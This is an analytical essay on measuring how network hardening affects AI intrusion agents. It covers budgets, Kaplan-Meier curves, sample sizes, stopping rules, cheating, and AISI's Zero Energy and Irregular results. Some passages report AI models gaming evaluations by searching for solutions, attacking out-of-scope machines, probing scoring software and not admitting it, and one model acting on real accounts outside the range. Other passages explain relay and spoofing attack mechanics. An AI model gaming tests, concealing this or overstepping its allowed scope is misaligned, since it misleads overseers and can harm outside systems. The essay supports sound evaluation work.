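A low token limit affects some hardening levels more than others. Suppose an agent needs 20 million tokens at level 0 and 60 million at level 2, where it has to find another route. With a limit of 50 million, it succeeds in every run at level 0 and none at level 2, so the controls appear to stop it. With a limit of 100 million, it succeeds in every run at both levels, and the controls appear to triple its token use. An attacker with money to spend can pay for the extra tokens, so a report that gives only the first result would mislead a company defending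 against such an attacker.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still complete harder tasks when given more compute. An experimenter can run a rough version of this check in a pilot by letting five failed runs at the hardest level continue to twice the limit. If two succeed, the limit was too low, and the experimenter should raise it at every level. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, and hardening levels should be compared the same way.

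A very large token limit wastes money, however. AISI and Irregular found that as the limit grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises, because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. A limit near the lowest cost per success suits experiments about attackers who watch their spending. To find the most an agent can do, the experimenter has to set the limit well above that point.

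### Survival curves

Medical researchers have long had a method for handling patients who leave a study before their outcome is known, and it also works for censored runs. In an invented example, ten runs at level 3 have a limit of 40 hours. Five succeed, after 6, 10, 15, 22 and 31 hours. One ends at hour 12 because a host computer crashes, and four reach the limit without succeeding.

The five successes took 16.8 hours on average, but this figure leaves out the unsuccessful runs, in which the network resisted longest. Averaging only the successes can make hardening appear to help the attacker. If a control stops all but the two luckiest runs, which finish in four and five hours, the average time to success drops to 4.5 hours.

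A survival curve uses all the runs. It shows the share of networks that the agent has not yet taken over at each moment. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of successes at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of runs still going just before it.

| Hour | What happens | Runs still going just before | Share not yet taken over |
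|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Success | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | Success | 9 | 80% |
| 12 | Host crashes | 8 | 80% |
| 15 | Success | 7 | 69% |
| 22 | Success | 6 | 57% |
| 31 | Success | 5 | 46% |
| 40 | Four runs reach the limit | 4 | 46% |

The curve falls below one half at hour 31, so the estimated median time to compromise is 31 hours, nearly twice the average time for the successful runs. The calculation includes the crashed run only for its first 12 hours. The estimated chance of compromise within 40 hours is 54%. Treating the crash as a failure would have given 50%, and excluding the run would have given 56%.

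The area under the curve, about 28 hours here, is the average time the network withstood the agent, counting at most 40 hours per run. If all ten runs at level 0 succeed and take 6.9 hours on average, the controls have delayed the agent by about 21 hours on average. This average is often a better summary of delay than the median, which doesn't exist if fewer than half of the runs succeed. The log-rank test is the usual way to check whether two such curves differ by more than chance.

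The method assumes that a run which ended early had the same chance of succeeding later as the runs that continued. That is reasonable if a power cut ended the run, but not if the agent crashed the domain controller. The assumption is also wrong for an agent that gives up at hour 10, because that run can no longer succeed. The experimenter should keep it in the calculation as unsuccessful until hour 40.

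The horizontal axis can show tokens instead of hours. Flipping the curve vertically then gives AISI's curve of success against budget, and a reader can find the success rate for any smaller limit without new runs. This works only if the agent could not see its remaining budget, since an agent told it has 100 million tokens may use the first 10 million differently from one told it has only 10 million.

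### How many runs a comparison needs

Ten runs per network is common but too few for most comparisons between hardening levels. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested on The Last Ones succeeded in 3 and 6 of 10 runs. The exact 95% intervals for their true success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. The lower end of the first interval is the true success rate at which three or more successes in ten runs would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

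Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, the nine successes would be spread over the 20 runs at random. A split at least as uneven as three and six would then occur with probability

$$p = 2\times\frac{10 + 450 + 5{,}400 + 25{,}200}{167{,}960} \approx 0.37.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose nine of the 20 runs. The numerator counts the choices that give the first checkpoint three or fewer successes, and the factor of two adds the equally uneven splits that favour the first checkpoint. A result this common is weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better. It would be equally weak evidence that a control works if the 6 came from level 0 and the 3 from level 1.

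Ten failures in ten trials are also consistent with a wide range of success rates, since the exact 95% interval reaches up to about 31%. (The 26% given earlier is a one-sided 95% limit, which is fair when only an upper limit matters.) The textbook formula, an average plus or minus two standard errors, would give an interval of zero width here. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, warns that such formulas assume large samples, which evaluations often lack.

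The number of runs needed depends on the difference that the experimenter wants to detect. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, with $\bar p$ halfway between them, 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs at each level is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

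Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 30% one takes about 42 runs at each hardening level by an approximate calculation, or about 50 with Fisher's test, which is more conservative. Detecting a fall from 90% to 20% takes only about ten runs per level, while a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 390. Small comparisons can therefore detect controls that nearly stop an agent, but not ones that hinder it slightly.

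A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that illustrative price, the factorial design, with 42 runs on each of its eight networks, would cost about $56,000 for 336 runs. This design allows a separate comparison between any two of the eight networks. If the average effect of each control is enough, 11 runs per network will do, which gives 44 runs with the control on and 44 with it off. Those 88 runs would cost about $15,000. At 15.4 hours a run, with one run at a time on each network, the larger design takes 27 days and the smaller one a week.

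Detecting an interaction of 30 points takes about 350 runs, roughly four times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size. Splitting the runs to see whether one control's effect depends on another gives an estimate with four times the variance of an average effect's estimate. The interaction of 70 points in the earlier example is large enough to detect clearly with 11 runs per network.

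These costs are probably too low for a hardened network. The $168 is for a successful run, and a failed run normally continues until it uses up its budget. At the same price per token, a failed run that uses 200 million tokens costs about $460. The total also excludes the cost of the computers and the people who build the range. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. Using a cheap open model could bring the cost of a graded comparison down to a similar level, but the results would then describe that model.

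Even 42 runs on one network provide evidence only about that network. If its builders left a service account with an unusually easy password, every run will include that weakness. Dividing the same 42 runs equally among three separately built base networks also shows whether a control's effect depends on such accidents.

### Stopping early

The experimenter can save money by starting with fewer runs and adding more where the results are still unclear. But testing for a difference after every few runs and stopping when $p$ falls below 0.05 makes false positives more likely. With five such tests, a security control that does nothing has about a 14% chance of appearing to work, instead of 5%.

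AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free program, optstop, that bases the decision to stop on precision instead. Under the main rule, described in Pilditch's accompanying paper, the program calculates a credible interval after each new result. This is a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). The program stops sampling once the interval is narrower than a width the experimenter chose in advance. A fallback rule stops it when further runs barely narrow the interval. Neither rule depends on whether the result is welcome. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is, because stopping just before a rare success could hide a dangerous ability.

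In Pilditch's validation, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and its scores differed from the full ones by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those evaluations had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each. AISI says that smaller designs may save less, and a hardening comparison is much smaller. At a success rate of 50%, an interval five points wide, as in the validation, would take nearly 1,900 runs, while an interval 30 points wide would take about 50. At 90%, the wider interval would take only about 20. Optstop would therefore save trials mostly at hardening levels where the agent nearly always succeeds, and the experimenter could use those trials at levels where it succeeds about half the time.

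The method saves whole runs without shortening any, so it doesn't conflict with the advice to use large budgets. It does require that the order of the runs carry no information. If all the level 0 runs come first and the provider updates the model halfway through, the levels differ in model version as well as hardening. Mixing the levels in random order from the first day prevents this and needs no extra resources. AISI also suggests beginning in shadow mode, in which all planned runs go ahead and the program only records where it would have stopped.

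### What to tell the agent about the defences

An agent told that the local passwords are random can save tokens by not trying to reuse one machine's password hash on others, or it may conclude that the task is hopeless. The prompt can therefore change the measured effect of a control. The best model for separating the prompt's effect from the control's is an experiment with people.

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment that varied both a network's defence and what the attackers knew about that defence. Each participant, a professional red-teamer, attacked a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines, half Windows and half Linux. Some copies also had 50 decoys, fake machines that answer network scans almost like real ones but cannot be broken into. The researchers kept the networks as similar as possible in every other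 respect. Some participants also read a warning: "There may be deception on the network."

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the first day's results for 123 of the 139 participants.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 35 people | 28 people |
| Decoys | 30 people | 30 people |

Decoys combined with a warning changed the attackers' behaviour the most, compared with the group that had neither. The decoys were still effective when attackers knew about them. An experiment that warned every attacker, or none, could not have shown what difference the warning made.

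The combined design also makes differences easier to detect. For a simple yes-or-no outcome, comparing two groups of 30 would have about a 65% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 30%. Comparing all 60 people who faced decoys with the 63 who didn't raises that chance to more than 90%. The researchers also had much more detailed data, including keystrokes, network traffic and the participants' own notes. The decoys logged four kinds of contact, from a single packet to an attempted login. The same categories are useful for grading alerts on an agent range.

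The researchers used a second day of attacks to test whether the effects lasted. They took the decoys and the warning away from those who had them on the first day, and gave decoys to the group that had neither. People carry their suspicions from one day to the next, but an agent can be kept from doing so by wiping its notes between runs.

It is not known whether agents respond to a warning as people do. A warning may affect people partly by causing doubt or frustration, while an agent may treat the same sentence simply as information. The experimenter can find out cheaply by making the warning a fourth switch in the factorial design. Running 12 trials on each of the eight networks, six with the warning and six without, takes 96 runs and costs about $16,000. The experimenter can then compare the 48 runs that had the warning with the 48 that did not.

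If the budget doesn't cover this, every level should have the same prompt, worded so that it is true at all of them. "The network may use security controls" is true at every level, just as the word "may" kept the Tularosa warning true in every condition. The prompt should not include a claim that a route exists, because nobody knows whether one does at level 4. It should also explain how the agent will learn that it has succeeded. On The Last Ones, AISI told models whether they had completed the task but gave no feedback on partial progress.

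### Cheating and faults in the range

An agent can reach the goal without testing the controls. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI found cheating attempts in all its cyber evaluations and by every model it checked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the study included five models with 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%, which would be about 67 of its runs. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not targets, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

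AISI found these attempts by having a language model read the record of each run, and it measured that monitor against examples that people had identified. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the tested models could not replace the monitor, because they didn't reliably admit an attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. For published capability results, AISI also has people review the records, and it says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used a language model to search its old records and had people confirm what it found. The confirmed cases included models that found the solution elsewhere and models that exploited the scoring.

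Reviewers should read the transcripts of failed runs as well as successful ones. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a success rate doesn't show how a model got its result, and that bugs in the test environment can affect it. Mistaking a broken tool for an effective security control is as serious an error as accepting a false success.

Cheating is likely to be most frequent at level 4, where there may be no legitimate route. Suppose that the agent takes over the domain in four of ten runs by breaking into the computer that hosts the range, and fails in the other six. Counting the four runs as successes gives 4 of 10, dropping them gives 0 of 6, and counting them as failures gives 0 of 10. None of these figures is clearly correct, because nobody knows what the agent would have achieved in those runs without the shortcut. It may have taken the shortcut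 because it was stuck, so treating the runs as censored could be too generous to it. The experimenter should report the four runs separately and give the range from 0 to 4 of 10.

The experimenter has to set the rules for such runs before the trials. Otherwise they will be tempted to accept an odd route only when the result is exciting. Three cases need a rule.

A takeover does not count if the agent used the equipment that runs the experiment, including the host computers, the scoring program and the monitoring. The Tularosa study put its time server out of bounds because an attack on it would have damaged the data. A takeover does count if the agent used an unplanned mistake inside the simulated company, such as a forgotten permission, because the purpose of level 4 is to find such mistakes.

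A fault is hard to judge when it is in a part of the range that a company would also have, such as a router that lets through traffic it should block. One workable rule is to count a route through the fault if a company at that hardening level could plausibly make the same mistake and the prompt did not put the machine off limits, and to report results with and without the runs that used it. If the fault gives the agent the same way in at every level, the only clean remedy is to fix it in the base and repeat all the runs.

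A run should stop immediately if the agent acts against real systems outside the range, whatever the run might have achieved. OpenAI explains that AISI classed some actions by an OpenAI model as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and were not necessary for the task.

Exclusions for technical reasons should not depend on the result. The Tularosa analysis left out 16 people: five from the first session because of data collection problems, ten from a session that started late and had less time, and one who did not meet the selection criteria. None of these reasons depended on how well the person attacked. Similarly, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* limited each model response to 90 minutes and repeated every run that reached the limit. Repeating only failed runs would raise the success rate.

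### Reporting checklist

A reader who wants to judge the result, or repeat the test, needs the following.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Hardening levels | The full definition of each level, the versions of any published baselines, and the results of the manipulation checks |
| Network | Number of machines, patch date, number of separately built bases, and any planted path |
| Agent | Exact model version, surrounding software, tools, internet access, and which safeguards were off |
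| Start and goal | The accounts and machines the agent controlled at the start, and the proof of success |
| Prompt | The full text, including what it said about the defences, the rules and the existence of a route |
| Budget | Limits in tokens, hours and money, whether the agent could see them, and how many runs reached each limit |
| Plan | The main comparison, planned number of runs, order of the levels, and stopping rule, with the date on which the experimenter fixed them |
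| Success | Successes and valid runs at each level, with exact intervals, and the estimated difference between levels |
| Effort | Survival curves over tokens or hours, and the cost of all runs, including failures |
| Routes | How each successful run reached the goal, and where the failed runs got stuck |
| Alerts | Sensor settings, alerts per run, time of the first alert, and whether anyone or anything responded |
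| Invalid runs | Every excluded or repeated run by level, with the reason, and the results with and without disputed runs |
| Review | Who or what read the records, what share they read, and how often the automated monitor missed known cases |
| Data | One line per run with its level, base, outcome, tokens, hours and reason for ending |

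## Zero Energy, a hardened network that two models compromised

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger controls than The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Mythos Preview finished in April, and nobody had planted an attack route in it. This is the best published evidence that an intrusion agent can take over a network whose builders tried to keep it out. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the controls, because AISI reported no runs on a copy of the network with them turned off.

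### The network, the starting point and the goal

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it, using threat modelling to work out in advance how an intruder might attack. SpecterOps, whose staff had helped design AISI's earlier ranges, also worked on this one, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI explains that it wanted to know whether a model could discover and use a route by itself in such a network.

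The network has three Active Directory forests, for corporate, management, and research and development. No trust exists between forests unless an administrator sets one up, so an agent that takes over the corporate forest doesn't automatically control the research forest. How much this hinders the agent depends on which trusts exist and whether administrators reuse passwords across forests.

The company uses single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services. This leaves fewer passwords to protect, but each one gives access to more services. Help Net Security also reports that the company uses endpoint protection, reserves a workstation for administrators' work, and signs or encrypts traffic inside the network.

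Signing blocks relay attacks, which the three-link intrusion doesn't use. In an NTLM relay, an intruder between a user's computer and a server passes the server's challenge to the user's computer and the response back to the server. The server then accepts the intruder as the user, even though the intruder never learned the password hash $h$. With signing on, the user's computer and the server derive a key from $h$ and use it to sign every later message. The intruder can't derive the key without $h$, so the server rejects anything the intruder sends next.

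The agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. They had a network connection but no domain credentials or internet access. AISI intended them to begin outside the protected part of the network and break into its external machines first.

Their goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and they had to prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in Administrator account. AISI gave them this objective and no hints about how to reach it. The hash counts as proof whatever route an agent takes, and its 128 bits are impossible to guess, so it suits a network where nobody knows the route in advance. AISI acknowledges that the goal is narrow. An agent can recover the hash without finding the research files, copying them out or keeping its access for a week.

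### Which of the three controls were on

The published descriptions make clear the status of only one of the three controls, Credential Guard, which was off because of problems with nested virtualization. The table compares Zero Energy with the five-level ladder.

| Level | What the ladder adds | Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random local passwords | Not mentioned |
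| 2 | Credential protection | Credential Guard off; protected LSASS not mentioned |
| 3 | Tiering, with dedicated administration workstations | Dedicated workstation; logon rules not mentioned |
| 4 | Repair of known faults; no planted path | No planted path; patches from before September 2026 |

The news site's list of protections is explicitly incomplete, so a control missing from it may still have been on. The network probably had a different random local administrator password on each machine, because a shared password is one of the first things a specialist looks for, and it would be odd for both SpecterOps and the NCSC to leave one in a network meant to resist attack. But this is a guess based on the builders' likely habits, and it is weaker evidence than trying one machine's password on another.

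Tiering is harder to guess from the list, because a company can buy a dedicated workstation and still sometimes let its administrators log on to ordinary servers. The list supports little more than "partial tiering, extent unknown."

Zero Energy therefore doesn't fit any level of the ladder, because it has the most demanding feature of level 4 but lacks half of level 2. An ordinary new office laptop may be better protected than AISI's range in one respect, since Windows now enables Credential Guard by default on suitable machines. For the same reason, someone who reads that a model "beat a hardened network" might reasonably assume that Credential Guard was on.

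The lack of Credential Guard may not have mattered much, though, because Zero Energy had no real users and so may have had few open sessions with secrets to protect. AISI could check this by repeating some runs with no privileged sessions open.

### Twelve of twelve, eleven of eleven, and none

| Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% lower bound | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
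| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None; number of runs not given | None | None | None |

For twelve runs, the lower bound on the true success rate $p$ solves

$$p^{12} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.735,$$

and for eleven runs the same calculation gives about 0.715. These bounds allow for chance but not for faults in the network, which every run shared.

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Mathur reports that the problem was unrelated to the test, so leaving the run out is fair. If the run were counted as a failure, the lower bound for 11 of 12 would be about 62%, and the conclusion would still hold.

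Help Net Security and Infobae report that Sol failed every time, but not how many runs it had. If it failed all of three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. With twelve runs, that limit would be 22%. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether Sol is unable to compromise this network or can do so only unreliably.

The gap between the models is secure all the same. If Sol had only three runs and the true success rates of Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equal, the three failures could have fallen anywhere among the 15 runs. The probability that all three would belong to Sol is

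$$\frac{1}{\binom{15}{3}} = \frac{1}{455} \approx 0.002.$$

More runs for Sol would make the probability smaller still.

According to Infobae, AISI accepts that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. If a time or token limit ended Sol's runs, they are censored, and the limit could easily matter. GPT-6 Astra's median time was about 2.8 times its successor's. If Sol were slower than Astra by the same factor, it would need about 118 hours, or nearly five days. Nobody has shown that Sol would succeed in that time, but an evaluator who stopped it after two days couldn't rule it out.

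Both Astra models have reached the maximum success rate, so time and cost are more useful for comparing them. The newer model's median run took roughly a third as long and cost roughly two fifths as much as the older model's. Its runs also varied a great deal. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

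The models also beat the builders' expectations. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian* that he had expected it to hold for much longer. According to Infobae, the two successful models finished much faster than AISI's human evaluators had foreseen. AISI's prediction was informed, but it was wrong by at least a month, and calling a network "hardened" because its builders believe it would resist attack relies on the same kind of judgement.

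### How the agents got in

AISI describes the successful runs as research. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen models do this kind of work on any of its earlier ranges. In an account of its open-weight model tests, it describes those ranges as hosts and vulnerabilities arranged into sequential attack chains.

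Part of the novelty may come from the range. On a planted chain, each step has a solution the builders know works, so a competent agent has little reason to experiment. Without one, an agent has to experiment to make progress. AISI could test this explanation by looking at Sol's records. If Sol also formed and tested hypotheses but chose bad ones, the network brings out this behaviour and the Astra models are just better at it. If Sol only tried familiar techniques until its runs ended, the behaviour is new in the later models.

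Random passwords, credential protection and tiering all limit what an intruder gains from stolen secrets. An agent that breaks a service by studying its protocol has less need of those secrets, at least for that step. It could therefore bypass these controls even if they all worked perfectly, much as DARPA's red teams bypassed the layers in their way. To judge whether this happened, an experimenter needs to list the controls that the agent defeated, avoided and never met in each successful run. A single repair might bring the score down to zero if all twelve successes used one route through one faulty service, but this is less likely if they used five routes.

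### Faults that made the task easier

AISI started the agents outside the network and had them break in, but the range's router was misconfigured. Every packet on a network carries a sender's address, which the sender can forge, so a router at the edge of a network should discard packets that come from outside but claim to come from inside. Zero Energy's router did not, so the agents could make connections that appeared to come from inside the range. From the starting machine, they reached protected internal services and the domain controllers without first taking over any external host.

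Diario TI reports that AISI's review had missed the error. Mathur quotes AISI's conclusion that the agents unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login credentials. That is a legitimate starting point, and many tests choose it on purpose. But it means AISI has shown only that an agent with a connection to the internal servers and no password can take over the research domain, not that an agent outside the company could get that connection.

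Companies do misconfigure routers, so by the earlier rule for faults in a range, these runs should count as takeovers of the network as built, but not of the design that the NCSC helped review. If all three models attacked the same build, the error doesn't undermine the comparison between them, because Sol had the same opening and still failed.

The patches predated September 2026. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so that model faced software missing at least ten weeks of patches. Newer patches would probably not have stopped the agents if they found flaws that nobody had reported. But if they used a flaw that a vendor had repaired in September, the result is better evidence about slow patching than about hardening. The three models came out between July and November, so the later ones may have known of flaws that Sol did not. This is a minor concern,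 because training data usually ends months before a model's release.

The models' cyber safeguards, which are separate from the network's hardening, were off. This was the right choice for measuring ability, but the public versions should refuse the same prompt. The network was running automated endpoint protection but had no security team to act on what it detected.

Zero Energy's other differences from a real company's network don't all affect its difficulty in the same way. It is small and runs entirely on its own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. It has no cloud identity provider, no real users and no old systems. An old server or a careless employee would have given the agents more to exploit, so in those respects the range may be harder to compromise than most companies' networks. A cloud identity provider would have changed the attack routes, but nobody can tell from this test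 how.

AISI responds to doubts about the test by arguing that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do. According to Engadget, it believes their capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported, because of the novel behaviour it observed. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

That argument is right about the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate can't rise above 12 of 12, so improvements would show up as faster runs or as success on a harder network. But the argument doesn't resolve the doubts about the network. The router error, the old patches and the missing Credential Guard each made the task easier or left its difficulty unchanged, and giving the agent more computing power doesn't correct for them. The result could therefore be a lower bound on the model's ability and still overstate how well it would do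 against the network AISI meant to build.

### How much the hardening achieved

Zero Energy and The Last Ones differ in too many ways besides hardening to be treated as a hardened network and a weak one, although AISI's press coverage sets them side by side.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted path | 32 steps | None |
| Intended start | Inside the network | Outside the protected part |
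| Actual start | Inside the network | Connected to internal services, without credentials |
| Goal | Copy data from a protected database | Recover one administrator's password hash |
| Endpoint protection | None | Automated |
| First model to succeed | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, all completed runs |

The descriptions of Zero Energy and The Last Ones are also easy to confuse. Mathur's article calls Zero Energy an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", which is AISI's phrase for The Last Ones.

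Token counts show that Zero Energy and The Last Ones are a poor pair for measuring the effect of hardening. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, its $50 run used around 22 million. No model in AISI's earlier tests finished The Last Ones, the weaker network, with fewer than 30 million. The $50 run probably used fewer tokens on the hardened network because the newer model needs fewer tokens for everything, which hides the effect of the hardening.

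One limit on the effect of hardening does follow from AISI's results alone. Let $P(0)$ be GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on an imaginary copy of Zero Energy with the controls off, and $P(1)$ its rate on the real one. $P(0)$ can't exceed 100%, and $P(1)$ is at least about 74%, so

$$P(0) - P(1) \le 1 - 0.735 \approx 0.26.$$

Unless AISI's runs were unusually lucky, the working controls lowered this model's chance of success by at most about 26 percentage points, and the best estimate is that they did not lower it at all.

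For Sol there is no such limit, because its $P(1)$ is somewhere near zero and its $P(0)$ could be anything. If Sol, which was released in July, would have succeeded nine times in ten without the controls, then the hardening stopped it almost completely, even though it did nothing to the newer models' success rate. If Sol would have failed anyway because it can't sustain a long attack on a three-forest network, the hardening made no difference to Sol either.

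It is also unknown how much the controls delayed the Astra models. The models might have compromised a copy of the network without the controls in two hours or in fifteen. A 13-hour delay would help a company whose security team works office hours a good deal, but it would not help a company with no security team.

A copy of Zero Energy with weaker defences would answer most of this, and it would be cheap compared with the original. If the medians are close to the averages, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost about $2,000 in tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven about $4,700. AISI had already paid for five months of building. It also seems to have had several copies of the network running at once, because the twelve November runs took at least 124 hours in total and the tests spanned four days at most. The weaker copy could be made by switching off controls in the finished network, for example by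 turning off signing and letting privileged accounts log on to ordinary servers. Sol is the best model to run on it first, because its success rate can rise from zero, whereas a model that always succeeds on the hard version can only show a difference in time or cost.

### The planned second version

AISI will correct the router error, strengthen the isolation between parts of the network, and test one starting position outside the network and one inside. It also expects to test models from other laboratories.

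Using both starting positions would fix the largest defect in the first test. Let $a$ be the chance that an agent gets from outside to the internal services, and $b$ the chance that it then takes over the domain, so its chance of doing both is $ab$. AISI has so far estimated only $b$. If GPT-6.2 Astra's $b$ is close to 1 but its $a$ is 30%, it would take over the company in about 30% of runs from outside, which would change how the December headlines should be read. Runs from inside estimate $b$, runs from outside estimate $ab$, and dividing the second by the first gives an estimate of $a$. That estimate would be rough at first. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 12 runs from inside and 6 of 12 from outside, $a$ comes to about 50%, with an exact interval from 21% to 79% even if $b$ is exactly 1.

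The second version could also become one of the first graded comparisons, with the December network as the less hardened level, but only if AISI changes one thing at a time. If it repairs the router, tightens the isolation and installs new patches together, and the success rate falls, nobody will know which change was responsible. Testing a copy of the old network with only the router repaired would help separate the effects. Comparing the old network with this copy would show how much the router error had helped the models. Comparing the copy with the full second version, at the same patch date, would show the effect of the tighter isolation.

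With twelve runs on each network, only a large drop would be distinguishable from chance. By Fisher's exact test, a fall from 12 of 12 to 7 of 12 has a $p$-value of about 0.04, and a fall to 8 of 12 has one of about 0.09. Comparing run times might reveal a smaller effect, because every run has a recorded time and the first set of medians differed by a factor of nearly three.

AISI also said it had meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. It warned that, at this pace, models could be able to solve new ranges before builders finish them. A range that can be made harder in steps would stay useful longer than one with a fixed difficulty, because AISI could start each new model at the level where the previous one failed.

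### Irregular's finding on "fully hardened targets"

Three months earlier, Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does not define that phrase, so its meaning has to be inferred from the tests. GPT-6 Astra is one of the two models that took over Zero Energy in every completed run.

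FrontierCyber, the largest of Irregular's three test suites, has 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a security objective that a program can verify, and none contains a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the Elite group, which Irregular had predicted would be the hardest.

The predictions were only partly right. Sol's success rate was 14% on the Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard, so the three groups were about equally difficult for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%, doing better on Hard than on Medium. Only the Elite group's difficulty matched its name. Hardening levels may also fail to match actual difficulty if a designer numbers them by how secure they ought to be.

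One of Irregular's case studies shows what "fully hardened" might mean. GPT-6 Astra found a memory flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code inside the browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, one of its main protections, which keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. In an ordinary installation, the attacker would need a second flaw to get through the sandbox.

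The model also found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. The flaw was present in the latest release, so keeping the software current would not have helped. Another flaw, in an up-to-date mobile device, let a program with permission to read text messages change or delete them. Neither target seems to have been what Irregular meant by fully hardened.

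AISI and Irregular can therefore both be right. In most FrontierCyber tasks, a model has to break one product. If every protection is on, the model may have to find several new flaws in a row, and it fails if it misses one. A company network contains many products, accounts and permissions, so an agent that can't break one service can try the next. The whole network may be easier to take over than its best-protected part. Zero Energy was also not fully hardened in the strict sense, since Credential Guard was off, patches were out of date and a router let forged traffic in.

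Time and token budgets may also explain some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. Irregular's assessment does not state a limit on time or tokens, but if its runs were much shorter, some of the failed ones might have succeeded with more time.

The distinction appears in OpenAI's rules for its Critical cyber level, which has two alternative conditions. The first, about zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, is close to what FrontierCyber tests. The second is that a model can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely resembles this second condition. According to Infobae, AISI's results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at the Critical level. That support rests on the second condition and does not contradict Irregular's negative finding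 about the hardest single targets.

### Do harder targets separate models better?

Both organizations tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so their results can be put side by side.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, short network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Irregular, short vulnerability tasks | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| Irregular, short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | 1 |
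| Irregular, FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 23 |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| AISI, Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | 100 |

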